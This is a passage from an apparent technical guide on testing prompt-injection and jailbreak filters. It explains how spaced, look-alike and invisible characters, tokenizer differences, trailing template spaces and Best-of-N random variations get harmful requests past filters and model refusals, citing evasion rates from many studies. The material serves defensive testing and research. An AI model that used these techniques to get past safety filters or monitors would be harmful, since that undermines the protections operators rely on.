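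The tester can then combine the two stages. For a given kind of text:

share of attacks that succeed = filter's miss rate × model's compliance rate

The compliance rate here is the share of attacks the model acts on, out of those that got past the filter. The figures below are invented, and the miss rates match those in the earlier hypothetical test of 100 attacks.

| | Plain | Spaced, model reads it badly | Spaced, model reads it well |
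|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's miss rate | 10% | 65% | 65% |
| Model's compliance rate | 40% | 5% | 35% |
| Attacks that succeed | 4% | 3.25% | 22.75% |

The filter performs equally badly in both spaced columns. Spacing the letters makes an attack more than five times as likely to succeed against the stronger model, but it doesn't help against the weaker one, which fails to follow most of the injections that get through.

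The table also shows how much protection the filter provides. If compliance rates would be the same without the filter, an attacker facing the stronger reader would succeed 40% of the time with plain text. The filter cuts that to 4%, but an attacker who knows to use spaced text can still succeed 22.75% of the time, slightly more than half the rate without the filter.

Testers should measure compliance only on the attacks that pass the filter. Suppose 50 of the 100 spaced attacks are short and 50 are long, and the model follows 40% of the short ones and none of the long ones, for an overall compliance rate of 20%. If the filter passes 45 short attacks and 20 long ones, multiplying 65% by 20% predicts 13 successes. The real number is 18, which is 40% of the 45 short attacks that passed. The product is too low because the filter tends to miss the attacks that the model is more likely to follow.

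*Overflip* (2026) shows that a filter's miss count can be misleading about which disguise does more harm. Of two ways to disguise harmful prompts, the one that got fewer past Prompt Guard 2 (71 against 92) led to more harmful answers from both models behind the filter.

Testers can also miscount successes. Zhang and colleagues tried an automated judge that wrongly labeled 61–70% of the answers to plain harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks, because it in effect counted every answer that wasn't a refusal. Their other judge wrongly recorded a refusal when a model merely repeated the garbled text. Searching the answers for "pineapple" avoids both problems if the tester excludes answers that only quote the attack.

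### Mistakes that make a test misleading

The easiest mistake is to test too few texts. If a filter misses 60% of 78 jailbreaks, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%. With 476 injections, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Applying twelve changes to the same 78 prompts produces 936 results, but they are not independent, because a prompt that is easy to detect in one form is often easy to detect in another. Measuring false-positive rates takes even more texts. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless messages could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

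Recording the verdict on each text lets a tester learn more from a small sample. If a change had no real effect, a flipped verdict would be as likely to go from missed to caught as from caught to missed, and the chance of seven flips all going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%. So if seven verdicts flip, all from caught to missed, the change probably did matter. With five flips the chance is 6.25%, which is weaker evidence. A tester who saved only the totals can't do this calculation. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of individual verdicts among twelve defects in their own methods and others', because they had kept them for only some of their conditions.

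Many researchers do not test harmless text as a control. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on disguised prompts and found that none measured how often altered harmless text was refused. They also checked two benchmarks of unnecessary refusals, which used only unaltered text. The 2024 audit of Prompt Guard included no harmless texts, altered or plain.

A high score can also mean that the filter was trained on the test's changes. One change in the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* test set imitates Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The developers had trained an early version of the filter on an imitation that treated a few letters differently, and that filter missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered with the test's version. After they matched the training version to the test version and rebalanced the altered examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Some of the gain may come from the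 rebalancing, but a buyer should still expect a higher miss rate on changes that the developers had not fitted their training to. A fair test includes some changes, or versions of them, that the vendor did not know about in advance.

The form of the training texts can matter as much as the attacks in them. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code. With false positives held at 1%, Liu found that PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the rest. Buyers should therefore ask a vendor what the filter's training texts looked like as well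 as which attacks they contained.

Bugs in a safety test tend to make the tested system look better than it is. Six of the twelve defects that Zhang and colleagues list made models look safer than they were, and only one made attacks look more successful. They argue that this happens because a broken safety test usually reports that no attack succeeded, and people don't look for bugs when the results are good. In a filter test, for example, a script might record a timeout as a blocked attack. Many such bugs will show up if every run has a few known cases, including plain attacks that the filter should catch and plain questions that it should pass.

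Results also go out of date. Mindgard reported its findings to vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, and Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledged the problems, so the published rates may not describe the filters they offer now. Mindgard recommends regular retesting with varied techniques. An operator should repeat the whole test after any update to the filter or its tokenizer, and also after replacing the language model, because the new model may be able to read altered text that the old one could not. Even an up-to-date evasion rate is better read as a minimum, because an adaptive attacker won't keep to a fixed list of changes.

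## Why filters misread text that language models understand

Filters for abusive comments and phishing links failed on disguised text years before anyone used detectors to screen chatbot input. The older filters were simpler, so their mistakes are easier to trace. Later work suggests several causes, all of which can affect the same filter.

### Toxicity and phishing filters before chatbots

In early 2017 Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity to help publishers moderate them. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) took nine phrases from the service's demonstration website and made small changes to the insulting words, such as doubling a letter or adding a dot inside the word. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. Putting spaces between the letters of a single word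 cut one phrase's score from 79% to 17%. The researchers chose the phrases and changes by hand and report that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes, so the figures don't show how often an arbitrary edit would have worked.

They also found the opposite mistake. When they added "not" to the phrases, so that the text denied the insult, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective apparently relied heavily on particular words, so it scored harmless sentences too high if they contained one and missed insults when the spelling hid it.

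*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested seven hate-speech detectors. Five worked on whole words and treated any word outside their vocabulary as unknown, while the other two worked on runs of one to five characters. Gröndahl and colleagues added a space inside each of the main words in hateful comments, and in a separate test removed all the spaces. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are hateful.

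| Detectors | Unaltered | One space added per word | All spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two character-based | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Five word-based | 0.43–0.76 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.00–0.01 |

An added space turns a known word into two unknown ones but leaves many of its short runs of letters intact. That explains most of the gap between the rows. The training data may also contribute, because the character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and the word-based ones on tweets.

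Google had improved Perspective by then, and the spaced phrase from 2017 scored 0.78 instead of 0.17. But when Gröndahl and colleagues changed the word boundaries in a different way and added one harmless word, all nine phrases scored 0.37 or less.

*Fall of Giants* (2021), a paper on attacks against commercial text classifiers, describes a case from late 2018 in which phishing links containing invisible zero-width characters got past the checks in Microsoft's Office 365.

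In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied changes that a human reader can't see. They made up to five changes in each of 250 toxic sentences and ran the sentences through a toxicity classifier published by IBM. Look-alike characters, reordering characters and deletion characters degraded its performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters harmed other systems in the study but didn't affect this classifier, most likely, Boucher and colleagues think, because its tokenizer discards them.

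Discarding invisible characters helps a filter when they only interrupt a visible word, but hurts when they carry the message. In Mindgard's later tests, this left filters with only an emoji to classify. Whether a character change works therefore depends on what the filter's software does to the text before classifying it.

### Different tokenizers

A detector can learn to treat certain tokens as signs of an attack. If a small edit makes the tokenizer split a word differently, the detector doesn't receive the token it learned to flag.

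Tokenizers differ in how easily this happens. Suppose a customer mistypes "weather" as "sweather". WordPiece begins at the start of the word and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary, so it may produce "sweat" and "her", and the weather is gone. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order and can also attach the stray letter to its neighbours before "weather" has formed. Unigram compares whole splits and picks the most probable. With invented probabilities for the pieces, the comparison looks like this:

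| Split | Probability |
|---|---|
| sweat + her | 0.00005 × 0.002 = 0.0000001 |
| s + weather | 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.000005 |

Unigram keeps "weather" whole here because that split is 50 times as probable.

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) tested nine detectors for prompt injection, toxicity and spam by making small changes to individual words. The changes got 2–25% of texts past the detectors that use BPE tokenizers, 12–79% past those that use WordPiece, and none past those that use Unigram.

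The comparison has a weakness. In a post for their company HiddenLayer, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, explain that tokenizers and model families come in pairs. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses BPE, and DeBERTa-v2 and v3 use Unigram. If all the unaffected detectors belong to the DeBERTa family, something else about DeBERTa could be protecting them. (HiddenLayer also sells a tool that identifies a model's family, so it has an interest in the family being what matters.)

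A further experiment in *TokenBreak* gives better evidence. Schulz and colleagues put a Unigram tokenizer in front of the existing detectors, and the average success rate of the changes fell from 33% to 13%. The detectors themselves did not change, so the tokenizer must account for much of the problem. The remaining 13% could have other causes, or the added tokenizer may work less well than one the detector was trained with.

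Days before that paper appeared, Chester (2025) showed in *Tokenization Confusion*, a report for the security company SpecterOps, that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 could also be misled, although it uses Unigram. The two findings are compatible because Schulz and colleagues tested one family of changes. A tokenizer that resists those changes may still misread others, since the most probable split is not always the one the writer meant.

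A buyer can reasonably prefer a filter that uses Unigram, but Unigram doesn't guarantee protection. It can keep a small edit from hiding a whole word, but it can't recover a word that has a space between every letter. Tokenizers normally don't build a token across a space, so all three methods produce separate letters. Spaced text defeated the first Prompt Guard even though it belongs to the family that resisted TokenBreak. Meta modified the tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2 to deal with this case. Unigram also doesn't help with look-alike characters unless something first converts the Cyrillic а back to a Latin one.

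Protect AI's two detectors are another reason not to judge a filter by its tokenizer. Both started from the same base model, but the newer one let through far fewer altered injections in the Mindgard tests. What the company did after choosing the base model evidently made a large difference.

### Small filters in front of large models

Many language models use BPE, so they too receive an altered word in fragments. In three demonstrations by Evans and colleagues, a BPE detector missed every altered prompt, but the language model handled each one as it had the original. Three examples are too few to prove it, but they suggest that understanding an altered word depends largely on what a model can do with the fragments.

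In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured this directly. They gave language models grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, once with normal tokens and once with every character as its own token. They fed in the tokens directly, so the characters were the same both times and any loss in accuracy comes from the fragmentation alone. The last column shows the accuracy on fragmented text divided by the normal accuracy.

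| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 41% |

The number in each name is the parameter count in billions. The largest model loses almost no accuracy, while the smallest loses more than half. Prompt Guard's backbone has 86 million parameters, about a seventh as many as that smallest model. The comparison is loose, because a detector only has to classify a text, whereas a single misread number can make the answer to a maths problem wrong. Still, the trend is so steep that it is unsurprising for a small detector to fail on text that a large model handles easily.

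Language models can also write out a clean version of the text before answering, which a detector that returns only a score cannot do. In a different test, Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character of the problem. Qwen3-30B, reasoning before it answered, solved 57.5% of these problems, and 72.8% when the prompt told it to remove the noise first. Without that instruction, and with reasoning turned off, it still began about two thirds of its answers by writing out a cleaned-up version of the problem. It was right 50% of the time when it did this and 33% when it didn't.

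Size is only part of the explanation, because a small filter can cope with altered text if it works on features that survive the change. One of the character-based detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues tested was a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the character runs it finds. Adding one space per word did not lower its score, while the scores of larger neural networks that worked on words fell sharply.

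That result is limited if there is a space between every letter. A run of five characters then holds at most three letters, so the detector would lose most of its longer letter patterns. Removing all spaces before training and running the detector makes any added spaces irrelevant, and Gröndahl and colleagues found that this lowered F1 by at most 0.03 for both character-based detectors.

### Training data without altered text

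Detectors also miss altered attacks because their training data didn't include any. When Gröndahl and colleagues added split words to the training data, the word-based detectors' F1 scores on text with added spaces recovered to within 0.06–0.10 of their original values. The result was even clearer for text with digits in place of letters, where one detector's score fell from 0.69 to 0.03 and rose to 0.76 after training on such text. The substitution always followed the same pattern, so the detector could learn the new spelling of each common word.

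The same treatment did almost nothing against text with all its spaces removed, where the word-based scores stayed at 0.02 or below. Removing the spaces turns each comment into one long word, which a word-based detector can use only if the identical comment appears again. More examples help only if the altered texts share pieces that the detector can recognise. These texts shared none that the word-based detectors could recognise, so adding the missing examples could not make up for the way those detectors split text.

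Language models seem to depend less on such examples. Zhuo and colleagues note that long sequences of single-character tokens are uncommon in training text, yet the larger models handle them well. They suspect that the models gradually learn to focus on the meaningful characters as the input passes through their layers. They found some attention patterns consistent with this, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

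A detector must also learn to classify text, not just read it. Even if its base model can partly understand spaced text, fine-tuning on plainly written attacks teaches the detector to associate the label "malicious" with ordinary spelling, and it may not apply that label when the spelling changes. The language model's task is easier in this respect because it only has to recover the text's meaning and then respond as usual.

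### Filters that inspect the wrong text

A filter can also miss an attack because it never considers the attack as a whole. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that prompts that detectors caught in short inputs could get past them in much longer ones, because many detectors inspect about 512 tokens at a time while the model behind them may take in up to 400,000.

Character changes make this mismatch worse. If every letter takes one token, 512 tokens hold only about 100 five-letter words, compared with several hundred words of ordinary English. An operator should therefore find out what the filter does when text reaches its limit, and measure that limit in the filter's tokens rather than in words or characters.

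The filter can also receive the right text and judge the wrong part of it. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, studied language models used as safety filters, which receive the text under review inside a prompt that explains the task. Added text, essentially a prompt injection against the filter, could lead it to grade a harmless passage, and the application would then forward the harmful request unedited. For each of the five filters in the main benchmark, at least one type of attack got past the filter on at least 93% of the requests it normally flagged.

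Kanwat also trained one filter to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. On attacks that were not in its training data, the success rate fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. An adaptive search with access to the filter's scores still got past it on 47 of 50 items. On 26 of those items, the search also succeeded with ordinary harmless text, so part of the remaining weakness was not caused by confusion about which passage to grade.

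Kanwat's study used only plain English requests, with no disguised text. Even a filter that deciphers every character change could therefore fail in the same way. Filter tests should cover prompt length and placement as well as spacing and look-alike characters.

### What happens when the language model improves

Recent models can read a lot of disguised text. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) added spaces inside words at eleven levels, from none to a space between every letter. At the highest level, the gaps between words look the same as the gaps between letters, so nothing marks where a word ends. Even so, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best accuracy on maths problems at every level.

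In a more exacting task, Tong and colleagues gave the models two versions of a long document and asked which lines were missing from one of them. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.0 Flash did worst with a moderate number of added spaces and partly recovered when spaces separated every letter. Other models did not share this pattern, and Grok-4.1-Fast mostly got worse as more spaces were added.

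Tong and colleagues suggest that models can read by words or by characters, and that half-broken text suits neither method. As evidence, they found that spacing words in a more regular pattern greatly reduced the dip for ordinary prose, while adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help Gemini, the only model they tried this with. Their explanation fits these results but remains a hypothesis. It is clearer that more distortion doesn't always reduce comprehension, so testers should try several densities of spacing and check the model's comprehension at each one.

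The models differ more when the text contains invisible characters. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, inserting one after every character lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on GSM8K from 94.4% to 88.5% and Qwen3-30B's from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three after every character, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 70.6% and Qwen3-30B scored 2.2%. An operator who switches from Qwen3-30B to DeepSeek-Reasoner could therefore make a harmless disguise dangerous, even if the filter stays the same.

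Reading disguised text more accurately also helps a model to classify it. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a benchmark of moderation on Chinese text with disguised characters, stronger models tended to lose less accuracy. In one set of results on three disguised versions of the text, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 61.8% on the original to between 37.6% and 55.4%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 67.5% to between 54.8% and 63.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 67.8% on the original and between 63.7% and 68.8% on the disguised versions. None of the three was especially accurate on the original text, which suggests that disguise was not the main obstacle for the best of them.

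These effects oppose each other. A made-up example shows how they combine by splitting the model's compliance rate into the share of spaced attacks that the model can read and the share of those that it then follows.

| | Older model | Stronger reader, equally compliant | Stronger reader that recognises more attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's miss rate | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Attacks the model can read | 50% | 95% | 95% |
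| Readable attacks it follows | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Attacks that succeed | 13% | 24.7% | 6.2% |

In this example, the upgrade makes the application safer only if the new model follows fewer than about 21% of the attacks it can read (40% × 50/95). Tong and colleagues measured reading and *SinoGlyphBench* measured moderation, but neither shows how often a frontier model follows spaced injections that it understands.

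It is safer to assume that replacing the main model while keeping an old, small detector widens the gap in how much disguised text each can read. The new model may refuse more attacks by itself, but the detector contributes less, because it misses the same disguises as before and the new model understands more of them.

### Why a weaker filter can't catch every encoding

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that no amount of engineering can make a filter reliably judge a language model's output by its meaning, because the model can follow instructions about how to express that output. Encryption is the clearest example. Shifting the letters of "xyz" back by 5, 4 and 12 places in the alphabet gives "sun", while shifting them back by 18, 10 and 19 places gives "fog". A filter that doesn't know the shifts can't determine which message the string contains.

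*LLM Censorship* also shows that the problem can be undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. It adds that someone can assemble a forbidden result from permissible pieces, so a filter that approves every piece may still let the whole result through. The paper concludes that developers should treat this as a security problem and contain it with the methods of computer security, rather than expect better classifiers to solve it.

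The encryption argument works best for outputs, because the user can keep the key from the filter. To decode an encrypted input, the model needs the key or a way to find it, and if the key is in the prompt, the filter has it too. To show that filtering inputs is also hard, one has to assume that the filter can't do the same work as the model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are significant computational barriers to filtering a model's inputs or outputs with only black-box access to the model. With this access, the filter's designer can send the model prompts and read its answers but can't use its internal workings.

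In a simplified version of the argument, someone locks a message inside a puzzle that takes ten seconds of computing to solve. The model has a minute, so it solves the puzzle, but the filter has only half a second because users don't want to wait longer for a check on every message. If a locked question about the weather looks just like a locked attack until someone solves the puzzle, the filter has to pass both or block both.

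This reasoning depends on several conditions:

- Puzzles exist that nobody can solve much faster than intended. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.
- The model can solve the puzzle and will act on what it finds.
- The filter has less computing available than the model and can't use the model's internal workings.
- The operator needs to accept harmless messages in the same locked form.

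Ordinary spacing meets almost none of these conditions. It has no key to find, and a program can delete the spaces from a message in far less than a thousandth of a second. Some results are ambiguous, such as "nowhere" and "now here", but a filter can usually resolve the ambiguity or check both readings. The theory implies that some encodings will defeat a filter weaker than its model, but not that any particular encoding will, so it doesn't excuse a vendor whose filter misses spaced text. Similarly, undecidability means that no program can answer every case correctly, but it allows correct answers in nearly all the cases that arise in practice.

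The operator can also work around the last condition on the list by having the filter refuse any message it can't decode. This would affect very few of the travel assistant's users, since hardly anyone asks travel questions in cipher. A coding assistant whose users regularly paste in encoded data could not adopt the same rule without refusing many legitimate requests.

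## When one extra space changes the model's own answer

While working on a different experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues at the National University of Singapore accidentally left a space at the end of a prompt template. The model, Vicuna-7B, began complying with harmful requests that it normally refused. They then deliberately added a space to the templates of other models and reported the results in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*.

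### The trailing-space study

They put each of 100 requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, into the model's default template, with and without a space at the end. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

| Model | Unsafe answers, normal template | Unsafe answers, space added |
|---|---|---|
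| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first four models changed far more than chance could explain. With only 100 requests, the small rises for MPT and Llama-3 could be due to chance. Falcon answered most of the requests even without the space.

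Larger models were not reliably safer. The 2025 version of the study adds Qwen2-72B, whose unsafe rate rose from 0% to 37% with the added space, and Mixtral-8x7B, whose rate rose from 22% to 79%. It also covers two closed models, which the researchers could test because the providers let developers write the beginning of the answer. A space did not raise the unsafe rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0% both times) or GPT-3.5 Turbo (19% without it, 15% with it). Some other single characters raised it to as much as 33% for Claude and 58% for GPT-3.5.

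The effect depended on where the space was. When Lin and colleagues put it at the start of Vicuna's template, or just before or after the user's message, the unsafe rate stayed at 3%. So a user who types a space at the end of a message doesn't cause this failure.

### Why a lone space matters

Vicuna's template ends with a role label and a colon, and the model writes its answer after the colon. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the next word, so a refusal would normally begin with a token such as `" I"`. *Say Anything but This* (2026) notes that vocabularies often contain the same word both with and without a leading space, and that a model represents them as different tokens.

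If the template ends in a space, the tokenizer has no following word to merge that space with, so the space becomes its own token. To start a refusal with normal spacing, the model would then have to produce `"I"` without a leading space. It has rarely seen a lone space followed by `"I"`, because the tokenizer would have encoded the same text as `" I"`.

*Are you going to finish that?* (2026) calls this the partial token problem, in which a prompt ends partway through what would normally be a single token. In some kinds of text, this can happen even when the prompt ends after a complete word. With Llama 3's tokenizer, 24.5% of the word boundaries in Chinese text fall inside a token.

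To find out what usually follows a lone space, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers. The next token was a number 96–100% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they compared, and 53% for Falcon's. They suggest that the space therefore prompts the model to start a numbered list. Lists are also common in helpful answers. In a collection of 365,184 chatbot answers with the refusals removed, about 27% contained a list with the item "1."

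The model picks each token based on the ones before it, including those it has just written, so once an answer has begun with "1.", a refusal is unlikely to follow.

The last token also has a special role in the calculation. Within a layer of the model, the last position gives each earlier position j an attention weight, which determines how much that position contributes to the prediction:

A_j = exp(xᵀHx_j) / Σ_r exp(xᵀHx_r)

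Here x is the vector for the last token, x_j is the vector for the token at position j, and H is a matrix of learned parameters. An extra token at the start of the prompt only adds a term to the sum, which shrinks all the other weights by the same factor. An extra token at the end replaces x, so some weights can fall much more than others.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on H, replacing x with some vector would bring the weight on a small set of safety-relevant tokens close to zero. Real models may not meet those conditions, and the proof doesn't show that the vector for a space has this effect. The proof explains why the end of the template is sensitive, but not why a space is so effective there.

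### Testing the explanation

The study's best direct evidence that the space disrupts the start of the answer is a comparison of the models' next-token predictions. Lin and colleagues listed each model's 5, 10, 30 and 100 most likely first tokens, with and without the space, and measured how much the lists overlapped. They overlapped very little for the affected models, especially Vicuna and MPT. For Llama-2 and Llama-3, the overlap was high, and nearly complete for the top 100.

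The evidence for numbered lists is more mixed. None of the models began an answer with a number without the space, but the published results show that with it Guanaco did so 98% of the time, Mistral 97% and Vicuna 82%. However, ChatGLM mostly began with letters, Falcon always began with punctuation, and MPT and the original Llama-7B always began with whitespace. ChatGLM's rate of unsafe answers still rose to 62%, and the original Llama's rose from 1% to 92%. Llama could have written a number after the whitespace, but ChatGLM evidently stopped refusing for some other reason.

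A broader explanation that fits more of the results is that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse at the exact point where its template normally ends. The extra space moves the model to a point where it has had little training to refuse. Llama-2 appears to be an exception because it normally starts every answer with a space. If the template already supplies that space, Llama-2 goes straight on to the first word.

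Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instructions from a public dataset. For one copy, they put a space token in front of each training sample. When the template ended with a space, the copy trained with the extra token gave unsafe answers to 23% of the requests, compared with 99% for the other copy.

This is good evidence that training can largely remove the weakness, and that Llama-2 isn't protected by its size or its tokenizer, which Vicuna also uses. It is weaker evidence about lists, because the training could have restored refusals regardless of what the model had been writing in their place. The fix was also narrow, since other punctuation at the end of the template still caused unsafe answers.

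### How much the unsafe rates can show

An answer without a refusal phrase isn't always harmful. Lin and colleagues read 80 answers, ten from each of the eight models, and agreed with the automatic label on 74. The exceptions included harmless answers, refusals in another language, and gibberish. Errors at that rate can't explain Vicuna's jump from 3% to 100%, but ten answers per model are too few to correct any one model's figure.

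Checking only for refusal phrases can be much less accurate in other settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which repeating unaltered requests appeared to succeed for 100% of them under this kind of check. The rate fell to 50% when a language model judged the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review.

Users normally can't edit the end of a template, and Lin and colleagues describe adding a space there as a way to probe models rather than a practical attack. Someone could tamper with a template in a shared software library, but a more ordinary risk is an engineer's typing error, which Lin and colleagues say is easy to make and hard to notice in a long template.

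Ordinary quality tests may not reveal the problem either. With the space added, Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3% under strict marking. A team that checked only accuracy could easily dismiss the small drop, even though the same space nearly tripled the model's unsafe rate.

### Evidence from newer models

The rates in the table are for models from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have published results from repeating the trailing-space test on models released in 2025 or 2026. The Llama results are a reason not to assume that newer models share the weakness, but several later studies show that small formatting faults still matter.

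Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, examined the start of the answer in five open models, including Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They measured this gap between two groups of possible first words:

gap = highest logit among refusal words − highest logit among compliant words

The refusal words include "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here". Inserting spaces inside words of the request turned the gap negative for 80–100% of the prompts on which it had been positive. But a language model that judged 167 of the resulting answers rated only 48% as harmful. Explanations based on the first token alone are therefore limited, because a model can start with a compliant word and still avoid giving a harmful answer.

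Changing the prompt format also shifted a model's first-word preferences in their tests. Qwen-2.5-7B's base model, which has had no chat training, had a positive gap on 41 of 50 harmful prompts in plain format but on only 17 in a chat template.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, studied a different engineering fault. Software that processes several prompts together pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens to make them all the same length, and should tell the model to ignore the padding. If a developer forgets that instruction, the model treats the padding as real input. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens in front of the prompt, but gave harmful answers to 77.5% of them with 128. The Llama-3 model in the trailing-space study was almost unaffected by one space, so a model family that passes that test may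 still be vulnerable to other formatting faults.

Formatting can affect accuracy even when the request is harmless. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a few worked examples in the prompt and changed only the character separating the examples. Across 30 separators, the gap between the best and worst score was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B.

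GPT-4o's scores ranged from 33.0% to 78.6% depending on the separator, although its average of 69.3% suggests that most separators worked reasonably well and a few did badly. Llama-3.1-70B was at least as sensitive as the 8B model. These results don't measure refusals, but they suggest that increasing a model's size doesn't by itself remove its sensitivity to formatting.

### Random variations and repeated attempts

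A user can't reach the end of the template but can send the same request many times with small differences. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried 25 random variations of each request on a range of open models. For Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, this raised the success rate by up to about 11–21 percentage points over a single unaltered attempt. The gain came from the variations, because the models always output their most likely next token and would have given the same answer to the same text.

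Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text. With random variations, at least one attempt succeeded for 41% of the requests after 100 attempts and for 78% after 10,000.

They found that the success rate S after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

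−log(S) = aN⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model. On this curve, each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(S) by the same number. For Claude, −log(S) falls from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase divides it by about 1.9. A curve through those two points gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues used results from the first 1,000 attempts to predict the rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

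*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that repeated attempts at maths problems follow the same pattern, so it isn't specific to jailbreaks. It can arise because some requests are much harder than others. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose there are only two requests, one with a 1% chance per attempt and the other with a 0.01% chance.

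| Attempts | Easier request | Harder request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 82% |

The easier request accounts for most of the early rise, and any further rise depends on the harder one. If requests vary widely enough in difficulty, the average can follow a power law even though no single request does.

The exact shape of the curve is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent switch to faster growth at high N may only reflect the limited number of requests in the test sets. An operator can use the curve to roughly estimate the success rate with ten times as many attempts, but shouldn't rely on it for much larger numbers.

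Varying a request works better than repeating it unchanged. After 500 attempts, Hughes and colleagues found success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high with altered text as with the original request repeated, depending on the model. Chance still matters a lot, because a variation that had worked once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when they sent it again.

Repeated attempts also multiply the errors of the person or program judging the answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will, after 100 attempts, have flagged about 63% of the requests that never succeeded. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reviewing every apparent success by hand. Vega and colleagues counted a request as successful only if the share of compliant answers passed a threshold, which they set with the help of human ratings.

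A single refusal is weak evidence that an application is safe. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times will miss the problem about 82% of the time, and needs nearly 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the same reason, readers can learn little from a published success rate without knowing how many attempts it is based on.

### Checks on a prompt template

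Engineers can prevent most template faults by confirming that the application sends the same template tokens the model was trained with. Finding those tokens can take some work. Lin and colleagues found a template configuration in the Hugging Face uploads of only five of their eight models.

Stray whitespace often comes from the template's own code. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* explains that Jinja, the templates' language, prints any whitespace around a block of text, so indenting the code for readability can add spaces to every prompt. Hugging Face strongly recommends putting a hyphen inside a block's tags to remove the surrounding whitespace.

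Another fault can occur if the application builds the prompt as text and converts it to tokens in a separate step. The template may already contain the special tokens that mark the start and end of a message, and the second step may add them again. Raschka warns in *why prompt templates matter* that the resulting prompt can look almost identical as text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* recommends doing both steps in one call, which avoids the duplication.

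A useful automated test compares tokens, not printed text:

1. Write a few short, harmless conversations, including one with a system prompt and one with several turns.
2. Produce the correct token list for each from the model developer's own template or training code, and store it.
3. Pass the same conversations through the production software and stop the release if any token differs.
4. Add a space to the end of the template on purpose and confirm that the test fails.

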